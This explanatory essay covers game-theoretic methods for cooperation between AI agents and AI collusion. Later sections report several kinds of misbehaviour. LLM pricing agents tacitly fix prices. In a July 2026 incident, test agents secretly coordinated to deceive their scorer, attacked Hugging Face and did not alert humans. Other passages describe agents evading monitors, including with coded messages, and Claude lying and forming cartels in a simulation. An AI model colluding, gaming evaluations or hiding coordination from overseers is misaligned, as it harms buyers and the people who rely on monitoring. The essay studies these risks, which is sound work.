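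These models are now old, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. They also had to adjust the ordinary prompts, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones about as often as to real ones. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a deployed agent might respond to hostile advertisements with its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. No threatening agent took part, so the experiment shows that a target can treat a substitute threat like a real one, but not that anyone would choose to make the substitute threat.

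### Would threateners go along with it?

If Bob's agent responds to both threats the same way, Alice has no reason to switch to burning money. She might stay with the advertisements out of caution, or because they would also win her some customers. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the substitute threat slightly cheaper. For example, Bob's agent could treat a threat to burn 95 dollars as seriously as a threat to spend 100 on advertisements, which would compensate Alice for the risk that the agent doesn't care about burned money. Bob could instead make his agent a little less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but that would also change how it treats people who have never heard of surrogate goals.

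The discount might encourage Alice to threaten slightly more often. A bigger danger is that people bargain harder once they know that conflict will harm them less, much as insurance can make drivers careless. Suppose that in Chicken a clash gave each player 1 instead of −9, and the agents knew it. Against a player who dares, daring would then give 1, the same as swerving. Against a player who swerves, it would give 5, compared with 3 for swerving. Both would dare every time and get 1, less than the 2.67 they averaged when a clash gave −9. This is why the agents in the desert game have to bargain as if a clash still meant war.

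Principals who know they are protected could spoil this by choosing more aggressive agents. The Center considers a party that demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side accepts a safe Pareto improvement, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. That party has become more aggressive even though its demand doesn't depend on the other side's choice. The safest course may be to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decisions, because the agent that sets the demands then has something to lose if someone carries out a threat.

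That timing could conflict with other safety rules. The Center worries that a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human was available. The Center suggests an exception for such cases, but this would let an AI change its own goals when nobody could check the change. A developer who adds the surrogate goal before release doesn't need the exception.

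Each side also has to verify the other agent's goals. Suppose both countries agree to play the modified desert game, but Alice's country secretly tells its agent that a clash is harmless. Alice's agent then demands every time. If Bob's agent still demands a quarter of the time, Alice's country averages 1.75 instead of 1. Bob's country averages 0.25, less than the 0.75 it would have had without an agreement. Bob's country should therefore refuse the agreement unless it can check the other agent's goals. Nobody can yet read those goals reliably from a neural network's weights.

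Bob has less reason to fake a surrogate goal. If he only pretends that his agent cares about burned money, and Alice suspects this, she can go back to threatening the advertisements. But even a genuine goal protects him only if he can convince her that it is genuine.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that principals can't put probabilities on how their agents will play. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead study principals who do assign such probabilities, possibly wrongly, and choose the program with the highest expected payoff. Their solution is to use programs that can renegotiate. Each program has a default plan and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. When two such programs meet, they work out the outcome of their default plans. If both rules give the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

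In the meeting example, each assistant can still insist on its own favourite slot, but if they clash, both move to slot 3 and each principal gets 1 instead of 0. Similarly, two countries could settle a dispute by lottery, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning a war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal never expects to lose by adding some form of renegotiation to a program, as long as the principal is certain that others won't punish this. Under similar assumptions, principals should also be willing to accept a fallback that gives each of them the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example, the fallback gives each principal 1, the same as giving in completely. The fallback therefore never makes a clash more attractive than giving in.

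This sets a minimum, but the players may still end up no better off than without renegotiation. In the modified game of Chicken, the players who always dared got 1 each, which is the corresponding minimum. The Center adds that an opponent might bargain harder against any program that renegotiates, without examining the program closely. It also thinks one of the paper's programs needs revision because offering the fallback unconditionally leaves an aggressive opponent with little to lose.

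### Promises that others can check afterwards

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* proposes commitments that can be checked without inspecting anyone's goals or code. The players first promise which real actions they will take after each possible result of a token game, which is a symbolic version of their dispute. They then play the token game by writing down their choices in private and revealing them together. Afterwards, anyone can check whether the players' real actions match their promises.

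In one example, two countries dispute a seaway and each expects to get 5 by default. No single agreement can give both more than 3.5, so neither would accept one. But they can agree to a token game that improves on the default result for every combination of choices, because each can keep believing it will win.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method to players who can also pay each other. Suppose that in Chicken, Bob can concede so completely that Alice gets 8 and he gets 0. He would never normally do this, because he always does better by swerving. But the players can promise to use this option after some token results and share the 8. This lets them turn every original payoff v into v/2 + 2.5, so 5 and 1 become 5 and 3, and a crash costs each player 2 instead of 9. Since the same formula applies to every payoff, the players' incentives don't change. In the symmetric equilibrium, each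 still dares one time in six but averages 3.83 instead of 2.67.

To see how often such improvements exist, the researchers generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. The table shows the percentage of all games in which each method worked.

| Method | Some safe improvement exists | Both players can gain | Both can gain, but prefer different improvements |
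|---|---|---|---|
| **Changing the agents' goals, as in the desert game** | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| **Token games** | 9.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| **Token games, and players can destroy some of their own payoff** | 10.6 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| **Token games, and players can pay each other** | 46.3 | 13.3 | 8.4 |

Payments make a large difference, but mostly by creating improvements that benefit only one player. They also give the players more to argue about, because the players must agree on which improvement to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can avoid this dispute by accepting whichever safe improvement the other proposes, since it will be no worse than the default. Random games are also a poor guide to real disputes. The desert game can be improved because the countries have peaceful options that they would normally be foolish to use, and many random games lack such options.

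None of the methods in the table can help in the original game of Chicken, where the players' payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except a crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outsider. The players promise that they will both actually swerve, whatever their tokens show, and will use payments to reproduce the original game's payoffs. If both tokens say "dare", the players pay the outsider a total of 24, which leaves each with −9, as a crash would have done. They sell the outsider the right to this payment in advance. An outsider who expects each player to dare one time in six should pay up to 2/3 for it, and that price would raise each player's average payoff from 2.67 to 3.

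The outsider must have no influence on the players, and the price must stay secret until they have chosen, so that it doesn't affect their choices. The players must also be able to pay a sum as painful as the crash itself, which would be difficult for two countries trying to avoid a major war.

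## Will trained agents find the cooperative outcomes?

Most remedies so far add a good equilibrium to a game and leave the bad one in place. Even when agents can read each other's programs, receive a measure of their similarity or sign binding contracts, all of them defecting is still an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach therefore depends on how they come to choose their actions, which developers usually shape by trial and error in training.

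Conitzer and Oesterheld consider equilibrium selection understudied. Many popular test games for AI are two-player zero-sum games, in which every equilibrium strategy is as good as any other. Finding some equilibrium is also easier than finding the best one. In other games, each agent may learn to play for an equilibrium that slightly favours itself, and their combined strategies may neither form an equilibrium nor produce a good outcome.

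### Why learners drift towards defection

Suppose Alice's agent cooperates with probability p and Bob's with probability q. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice's average payoff is

1 + 2q − p.

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent towards behaviour that has earned it more reward. If Alice's agent learns only from its own reward, each adjustment lowers p, whatever q is. Alice would earn more if q rose, but Bob's agent lowers q for the same reason.

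Repetition should help, because Bob's agent can respond to what Alice's agent did last. Let r be how much more likely his agent is to cooperate after hers cooperates than after hers defects. If his agent responds only to her agent's last move, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 now and raises her expected payoff in the next round by 2r, which is worth 2rγ today. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if r is above 1/(2γ), which is always more than 1/2. Agents that start with random habits hardly reciprocate, so both learn to defect, and then neither gains by starting to cooperate.

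*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) traces this finding to Sandholm and Crites's 1996 work on small neural networks. It also holds when agents can predict each other. In the experiments in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020), each agent based its move on a prediction of the other's, with a small chance of moving without one, as in the ε-grounded FairBot. Simple learners always ended up defecting, even though a cooperative equilibrium was available in a single round.

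Language models start out more cooperative, but ordinary training can remove this tendency. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own rewards in three repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's payoff started above the level for mutual defection and fell towards it during training. The models also ended up playing greedily in the other two games.

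### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

An ordinary learner improves its score against the other agent's current strategy. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a rule called LOLA, which improves an agent's score against the strategy the other agent will have after its next learning step. That step depends partly on what the LOLA agent does, so the LOLA agent also steers the other agent's learning in its own favor.

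Hutter illustrates the difference with a game about dividing 10 dollars. Alice's agent can offer Bob's agent an even split, or keep 8 dollars and offer 2. If Bob's agent rejects the uneven offer, both get nothing. If Bob's agent is an ordinary learner, it becomes more willing to accept the uneven offer, since 2 dollars is better than none. Once it accepts more than five-eighths of uneven offers, Alice's agent earns more from them than from even splits and learns to make them. If Bob's agent is a LOLA agent, it sometimes becomes less willing to accept, because that teaches Alice's agent to offer even splits.

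In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can teach its partner to cooperate by raising its own r. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat, while two ordinary learners defected. A LOLA agent also earned more than an ordinary learner when the two met, so each principal had a reason to adopt LOLA. More elaborate learners that tried to anticipate LOLA did no better.

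In a single round with hidden strategies, Alice's agent can't use LOLA to steer Bob's, because Bob's agent gains by lowering q whatever Alice's does. But when Hutter used LOLA to train agents that could predict each other, they reliably learned to cooperate in a single round, using programs much like the ε-grounded FairBot. In Chicken, the same combination could end in a crash, because each agent tried to make the other swerve.

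Part of the trouble is that LOLA treats the other agent as an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this arrogance, since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several proposed repairs. One, COLA, makes the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. Another, SOS, reduces the shaping when it would make learning unstable.

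Hutter shows why principals might not adopt SOS, the more stable rule. In one game, each agent picks a number and gets twice that number minus the square of the two numbers' sum. Two SOS agents settle on numbers that add up to 1, for a combined payoff of 0. At the learning rate Hutter used, two LOLA agents push the sum up to about 1.31, for a combined payoff of −0.82. But a LOLA agent exploits an SOS agent, and LOLA is better for a principal whatever the other principal chooses, so the choice of learning rule is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

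### Cooperation from a mixed set of partners

LOLA needs the other agent's internal parameters, or an estimate of them, and an assumption about how that agent learns. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced cooperation without either. They trained small networks on 100-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network played half its matches against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random, and had to infer from the moves what kind of partner it had.

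Playing many different partners taught the networks to adapt within a match. That made them open to extortion, in which a partner rewards them just enough to keep them cooperating while it takes more than its share. A new network trained against a frozen adaptive network learned to extort it. When the researchers then trained two extorting networks against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated.

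The networks learned to defect if they trained only against another learner. They also defected if researchers told them at the start which partner they were facing, because the networks then didn't have to learn to adapt. Information that would help a player in a program game can therefore prevent cooperation if networks receive it during training. The experiment covered one game and small networks, so it is uncertain how far this applies to language models.

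### Agents that predict themselves

A standard learning agent leaves itself out of its model of the world, so it doesn't treat its own choices as evidence about anyone else's. Meulemans and colleagues describe embedded agents, which treat their own behaviour as part of the world they predict. Such an agent considers many possible universes, each containing its own policy and everyone else's, and updates their probabilities based on both its actions and its observations. In effect, it follows evidential decision theory, so if it thinks another agent may be its copy, it takes its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate too.

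In one example, two identical embedded agents play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and care only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being its copy and the remaining probability to the other being an unrelated agent. Cooperating is better for an agent once it assigns a probability above 1/2 to the other being its copy, the same threshold as in the similarity equilibrium.

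If α is below 1/2, both defect at first. But every round in which they make the same move is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that an unrelated agent would have defected in every round so far. The agents start cooperating when

α/(1 − α) > m.

Suppose α is 5 per cent, and 2 per cent of unrelated agents always defect while the rest are equally likely to cooperate or defect in each round. After four rounds of mutual defection, m is about 8.1 per cent, which is still too high. After five rounds it is 5.1 per cent, below the required 5.3, so the two copies cooperate from the sixth round on. If 10 per cent of unrelated agents always defected, m would never fall below 5.3 per cent, and the copies would defect forever.

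The agents' starting beliefs therefore determine which equilibrium they reach. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, because describing a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as much information as describing one with two different agents. They also prove that if embedded agents' initial beliefs give some weight to the truth, including the truth about themselves, the agents end up acting optimally given beliefs that their observations don't contradict. Their ideal agent considers every computable universe, which no real machine can do.

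Weis and colleagues built a small, practical agent similar to this one. Their network predicts its own moves, its partner's moves and the rewards, simulates how the match might continue, and shifts towards moves that turn out well. It learned to cooperate when it trained with the mixed set of partners but not when it trained only against another learner, so predicting its own moves was not enough to produce cooperation.

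### Policies that take the other policy as input

Learning agents also have trouble because each tries to infer the other's strategy from past moves while that strategy is changing. Lin and colleagues had a language model write programs that avoid this problem, because each program can read the other's current code and only one player revises at a time. But the tests covered only games in which both players wanted the same outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result would depend on the starting point, because the best reply to a program that always defects is any program that defects against it, while the best reply to CliqueBot is another CliqueBot.

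### What designers can set directly

Evolution and markets select whichever agents happen to do well. Designers can also choose an agent's parts directly. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite a 2019 paper by Conitzer on drawing the boundaries between agents so that they cooperate.

- **Preferences.** A developer decides how much an agent values later rewards. An agent that gets its reward for each deal separately has a γ of 0, so no threat of retaliation can deter it. A developer can also make an agent care about the other side's payoff, though others can then exploit it.
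- **Beliefs.** An embedded agent with α above 1/2 cooperates from the first round. If the other agent turns out to be a defector, their moves differ at once, which rules out that they are copies. The mistake costs 1 point in a repeated game, but in a single encounter there is no later round in which to correct it.
- **Memory.** Suppose an agent plays ten rounds against tit for tat and can't keep count of them. A single defection gains it 1 and costs it 2 in the following round, unless it happens to fall in the last round. On average it loses 0.8.
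- **Boundaries.** In the service-quality game, two agents with separate rewards both choose a quality of 0 and get 4 between them. One agent that set both quality levels and received both payoffs would choose 7 for each and get 18. A designer can also draw boundaries in time, since an agent that loses its memory after every task is in effect a series of strangers.

A single company can set all of these for its own agents. Alice and Bob would have to agree on them, and each may prefer an agent that wins.

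### Which agents will people choose?

Piche and colleagues provide figures for this choice in a game they designed, Trust-and-Split. In each round, two language models divide ten coins. A private draw makes each coin worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. They do best by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more. Each player then averages 50 per round if they take turns having the higher value. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5.

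The researchers trained the same Qwen model in three ways. One version learned from its own reward and became greedy. Another learned from the sum of both players' rewards. The third used Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOLA that needs little enough compute to be practical for large models. When the agent has recently done better than expected, this method reinforces moves that also benefit its partner, and it discourages such moves when the agent has done worse. The agent learns to reciprocate, though training requires access to both players' results. The table shows the average payoff to Alice.

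| Alice's agent | Bob's is greedy | Bob's learned from summed rewards | Bob's reciprocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Summed rewards** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Reciprocating** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

If Alice and Bob both use agents that learned from summed rewards and Alice switches to a greedy one, she gains only 0.7 while Bob loses 32.4. A customer who compared agents by their earnings would still pick the greedy one.

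If the choice is between greedy and reciprocating agents, each is the best reply to itself, so the principals have a fairly mild equilibrium selection problem of their own. Compared with choosing a greedy agent, Alice loses 1.3 by choosing a reciprocating one if Bob's is greedy, and gains 11.6 if his reciprocates too. Reciprocating is therefore the better choice if the chance that Bob does the same is above about 10 per cent. However, the payoffs for reciprocating agents varied widely between training runs, and two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. In *CoopEval*, selection also favoured cooperation once agents could meet again or sign contracts.

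### Does joint training carry over to other developers' agents?

Developers have strong reasons to train copies of their own models to work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that a team of Claude agents outperformed a single one by 90 per cent on Anthropic's internal research test. It expects labs to replace hand-written rules for such teams with training, but says cooperation is much less certain between agents that come from different labs and have competing interests.

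Copies that share a task will often share a reward, as the agents trained on summed rewards did. Those agents did almost perfectly with one another and very badly against greedy ones. If the comparison holds, training a team for joint success could leave its members unprepared to deal with outsiders.

More evidence shows exploitation carrying over to other developers' models than shows cooperation doing so. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to take more than its share of the coins they were dividing. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which would mean it valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Neither opponent was being trained, so neither could learn to resist.

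A reciprocating agent held up better. When the researchers trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it, the new agent learned to cooperate, but both were Qwen models. They also tried Advantage Alignment on Olmo 3, a model from another developer, without adjusting the settings. In all three runs, training broke down and the model produced malformed text. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) used a related method, ShapeLLM, to show that language-model agents can influence how their partners learn, but Piche and colleagues note that this method can steer partners into being exploited.

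Training against a wider range of partners might help, as it did for Weis and colleagues. But their unfamiliar partners used simple fixed strategies, whereas another company's agent may also be learning.

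## When does cooperation among AI agents harm everyone else?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma story, two suspects cooperate by keeping quiet so that the prosecutor can't convict them of a serious crime. The payoff table leaves out the effects on the prosecutor and on the pair's possible future victims. A method that raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2 works equally well whether their cooperation helps or harms outsiders. The two charitable funds help people outside the game when they cooperate to fight global warming, while two shops that cooperate to keep prices high make their customers pay more.

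Collusion is cooperation among agents that works against the people or rules they are meant to serve. Sellers' agents that cooperate to keep prices high may benefit the sellers, but they undermine the competition that market rules exist to protect.

### The sellers' dilemma

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a standard market model in which four sellers each pay 1 per unit they supply. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, all four charge 1.33 and each earns 0.08. If all four charged 2.05, as a monopolist would, each would earn 0.20. But if one of them then cut its price to 1.50, it would earn 0.34 and the others would earn 0.08 each.

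Cooperation among these sellers means charging 2.05. At that price, nearly a quarter of potential buyers buy nothing, compared with under 2 per cent at the competitive price. By the usual measure of buyers' gains from trade, buyers lose a total of 0.66 per round, while the four sellers together gain only 0.48.

Sellers can sustain the high price when they compete repeatedly. A seller who undercuts the others gains 0.14 once. If the others respond by charging 1.33, the undercutter loses about 0.12 in each round of the price war, so two rounds are enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

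Software can learn to keep prices high without anyone intending it. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had sellers set prices with Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, punished price cuts, and then returned to the high price. Lee notes that researchers still dispute such results, because programs that explore too little can end up with high prices by accident. Q-learning also needs a long and costly training period, and competitors can easily exploit it.

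Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices, which quickly rose above the competitive level.

Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. Under one set of instructions, the agents earned close to monopoly profits. Under another, which mentioned that a lower price usually increases sales, they set substantially lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The agents given the first instructions already had this information, since they stated it correctly when asked.

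Because researchers can return an agent to an earlier round, Fish and colleagues could also test why prices stayed high. They replaced the agent's own plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let the game continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so planning to avoid a price war was at least part of the cause. The main results also held for GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. Anthropic describes the game only briefly and doesn't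 say how often this happened.

### Real markets and the law

Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better price-setting alone should have raised a single adopter's margins too. Lee also cites a study that found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, which is collusion without communication.

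Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that firms adopted language models for pricing too recently to produce similar data. They note that Delta already uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

Competition law generally requires proof of an agreement. Agents that settle on minimum prices in a private channel resemble an ordinary cartel, though perhaps no human knew about it. Agents that match prices on a public board may not have made any agreement. Fish and colleagues consider existing enforcement least suited to collusion that software learns by itself.

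Authorities have stronger grounds to act when firms share information. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted information-sharing as a way to coordinate. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, a senior official in the department warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The speech puts pressure on firms to understand their pricing software, but it can't settle whether it is illegal for agents to match prices on their own.

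### Cooperation that nobody authorised

Agents that fix prices make money for their principals, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents cooperated against OpenAI's own purposes. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), to which a researcher from Redwood Research contributed.

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills and intended each to work alone. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and in about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of their joint work aimed to trick the program they believed would score them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

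Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of computing budget, or that believed they had disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they shouldn't have. One agent still had a very large budget and hesitated, but others urged it on. It concluded that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was rational.

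An agent that already expects to fail loses nothing by helping, so it isn't facing a Prisoner's Dilemma. In some cases of apparent self-sacrifice, the agents may therefore have thought they had little to lose. But agents also shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and METR didn't notice any trying to free-ride on others' work.

METR used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. Of these agents, 97 sought information about the scoring or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 were trying to help their peers or the group. The tools sometimes made mistakes, and METR had no time to check the classifications in detail. The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the attackers.

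The transcripts give stronger evidence that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

It is still unclear why the agents were so ready to help one another. Their written reasoning may not reflect what drove them, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written by Anderson for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI believes one cause was training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which made them more inclined to defer to others. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on the same model, so they might also have expected one another to reason alike, or have seen the group's success as their own. The transcripts are not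 enough to distinguish between these explanations.

It is also unclear how typical the incident was. OpenAI describes the main model as an internal prototype that it never intended to release, and Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring for the test. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated across test runs by using public code repositories.

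Anderson also suggests that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help. Anderson calls the evidence from July mixed, since the group pursued only the modest goal of cheating on a test.

### Limiting what agents know about each other

The most direct remedy is to withhold the information that makes cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues consider developers who use one AI system to check another. If each system could gain by reporting the other, the two face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent, and the people who rely on the reports are not players. In their simulations, more transparency led to more cooperation, so they suggest that designers control what agents can learn about one another.

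Limiting agents' information about each other can also reduce harmful cooperation in markets. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents set prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. When one of them had less access to its competitor's past prices, the markup fell to 7 per cent.

But the same information often has good uses. A public board of listings lets sellers match prices, but also lets buyers find the cheapest offer. Hiding an agent's identity would make it harder for others to collude with the agent, but also harder to hold the agent to its promises. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July.

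Transparency can create legal risk. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises companies not to disclose anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could interpret disclosure as communicating with competitors. If two shops used programs like DupocBot to set their prices and published the code, they would indeed give each other the means to collude.

### Mixing models from different developers

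If copies cooperate because they reason alike, a mixture of models might collude less. Lee tested this with the cheapest models from four developers, set to use little or no reasoning. Each combination of sellers played 20 runs of 200 rounds.

When all the sellers in a market used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a monopoly, Gemini sellers 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly price and drove buyers away.

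Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, and only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive on its own. Adding Gemini tended to increase collusion, because it started with the highest prices and kept them high, while adding Claude tended to reduce collusion.

Keppo and colleagues found that differences in model size matter less than other differences between sellers. Most of the agents in the study were based on DeepSeek-R1.

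| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22% |
| **A larger and a smaller model, both patient** | 21% |
| **One patient agent and one short-sighted agent** | 10% |
| **One patient agent and one Q-learning program** | 2–8% |
| **Three patient agents** | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 11% |
| **Five patient agents** | 3% |

Adding sellers eventually made collusion harder here, but Lee's four Claude sellers colluded, and Anthropic's groups had up to eight members. Regulators therefore can't rely on a particular number of competitors to keep prices down.

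The case for mixing models is stronger when one AI system monitors another. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, because whatever makes one instance go wrong is likely to affect its copies too. But a monitor from another developer may understand the system less well and work with it less smoothly on legitimate tasks.

### Monitoring what agents say and do

In Anthropic's game, a monitor that could read the private channel would have caught the agents agreeing on minimum prices, but it would have found nothing once they were only watching the public board.

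Reading each agent's reasoning may not solve this. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared what nine models wrote about their pricing with what their prices responded to. The most collusive model was open about its intention to cooperate but described the causes of its prices inaccurately. With three sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of which competitors it was responding to, and still kept prices above the competitive level. An agent can therefore explain a collusive price accurately without writing anything a monitor would object to.

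Penalising agents when a monitor catches them colluding can also teach them to hide it. Anderson warns that if collusion still earns a high reward, training could push agents towards subtler methods, including coded messages.

Monitoring on this scale is also expensive. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits over six days to study the July incident, and still had to rely heavily on AI tools whose work it couldn't fully check. A regulator could watch prices instead of messages, but would then need to know what the competitive price should be.

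### Making principals pay

Liability for collusion gives principals a reason to prevent it, even if they never asked their agents to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies on sellers based on DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the sellers' payoffs brought prices close to that level. Adding a new competitor had the strongest effect.

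Lee similarly reports in *Institutional AI* (2026) that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so the effect of a prompt may depend on the model.

As with bonds, damages have to be larger if authorities rarely detect cheating. But a very large penalty would be harsh on a firm whose prices were high for innocent reasons, and it could also fall on a merchant who acted in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no, although agents based on GPT-4 had done something close to that in their experiment.

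Liability can also be hard to assign. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini sellers did the most to raise the price, but the Claude and DeepSeek sellers earned more by charging a few cents less. A law that punished only the sellers that led the price rise would miss those that profited most.

Developers could instead train agents to be less cooperative, but this has its own dangers. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business, Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels in a simulated market. When Anthropic left this training out for a later model, the behaviour disappeared.

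### Deciding case by case

No single level of transparency suits every group of agents. A designer can start by asking who is outside the group and how the agents' cooperation would affect them.

| Agents | What cooperation means | Effect on outsiders | Transparency between the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two charitable funds** | Both fight global warming | People everywhere benefit | Encourage |
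| **Agents of two hostile countries** | They settle without a war | Civilians are safer | Encourage, but protect military secrets |
| **Competing sellers** | They keep prices high | Buyers pay more or go without | Limit |
| **An AI system and its monitor** | Neither reports the other | People rely on false assurances | Limit, especially what the system knows about its monitor |

In many cases, cooperation has both benefits and harms. If the agents of two delivery firms share their routes, they can save fuel by combining trips, but they may also learn enough to divide up the customers. The firms could use separate agents for routes and prices and allow only the route agents to communicate with each other. Since designers can run the same agents repeatedly, they could also compare what customers pay with and without this communication before deciding whether to allow it.

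A seller could also let a regulator inspect and test its pricing agent in confidence, without helping competitors predict its prices. But inspecting or testing each agent alone could miss collusion, because an agent that prices competitively against one rival may collude with another. The regulator would have to run the sellers' agents together, and repeat the tests as firms update them.
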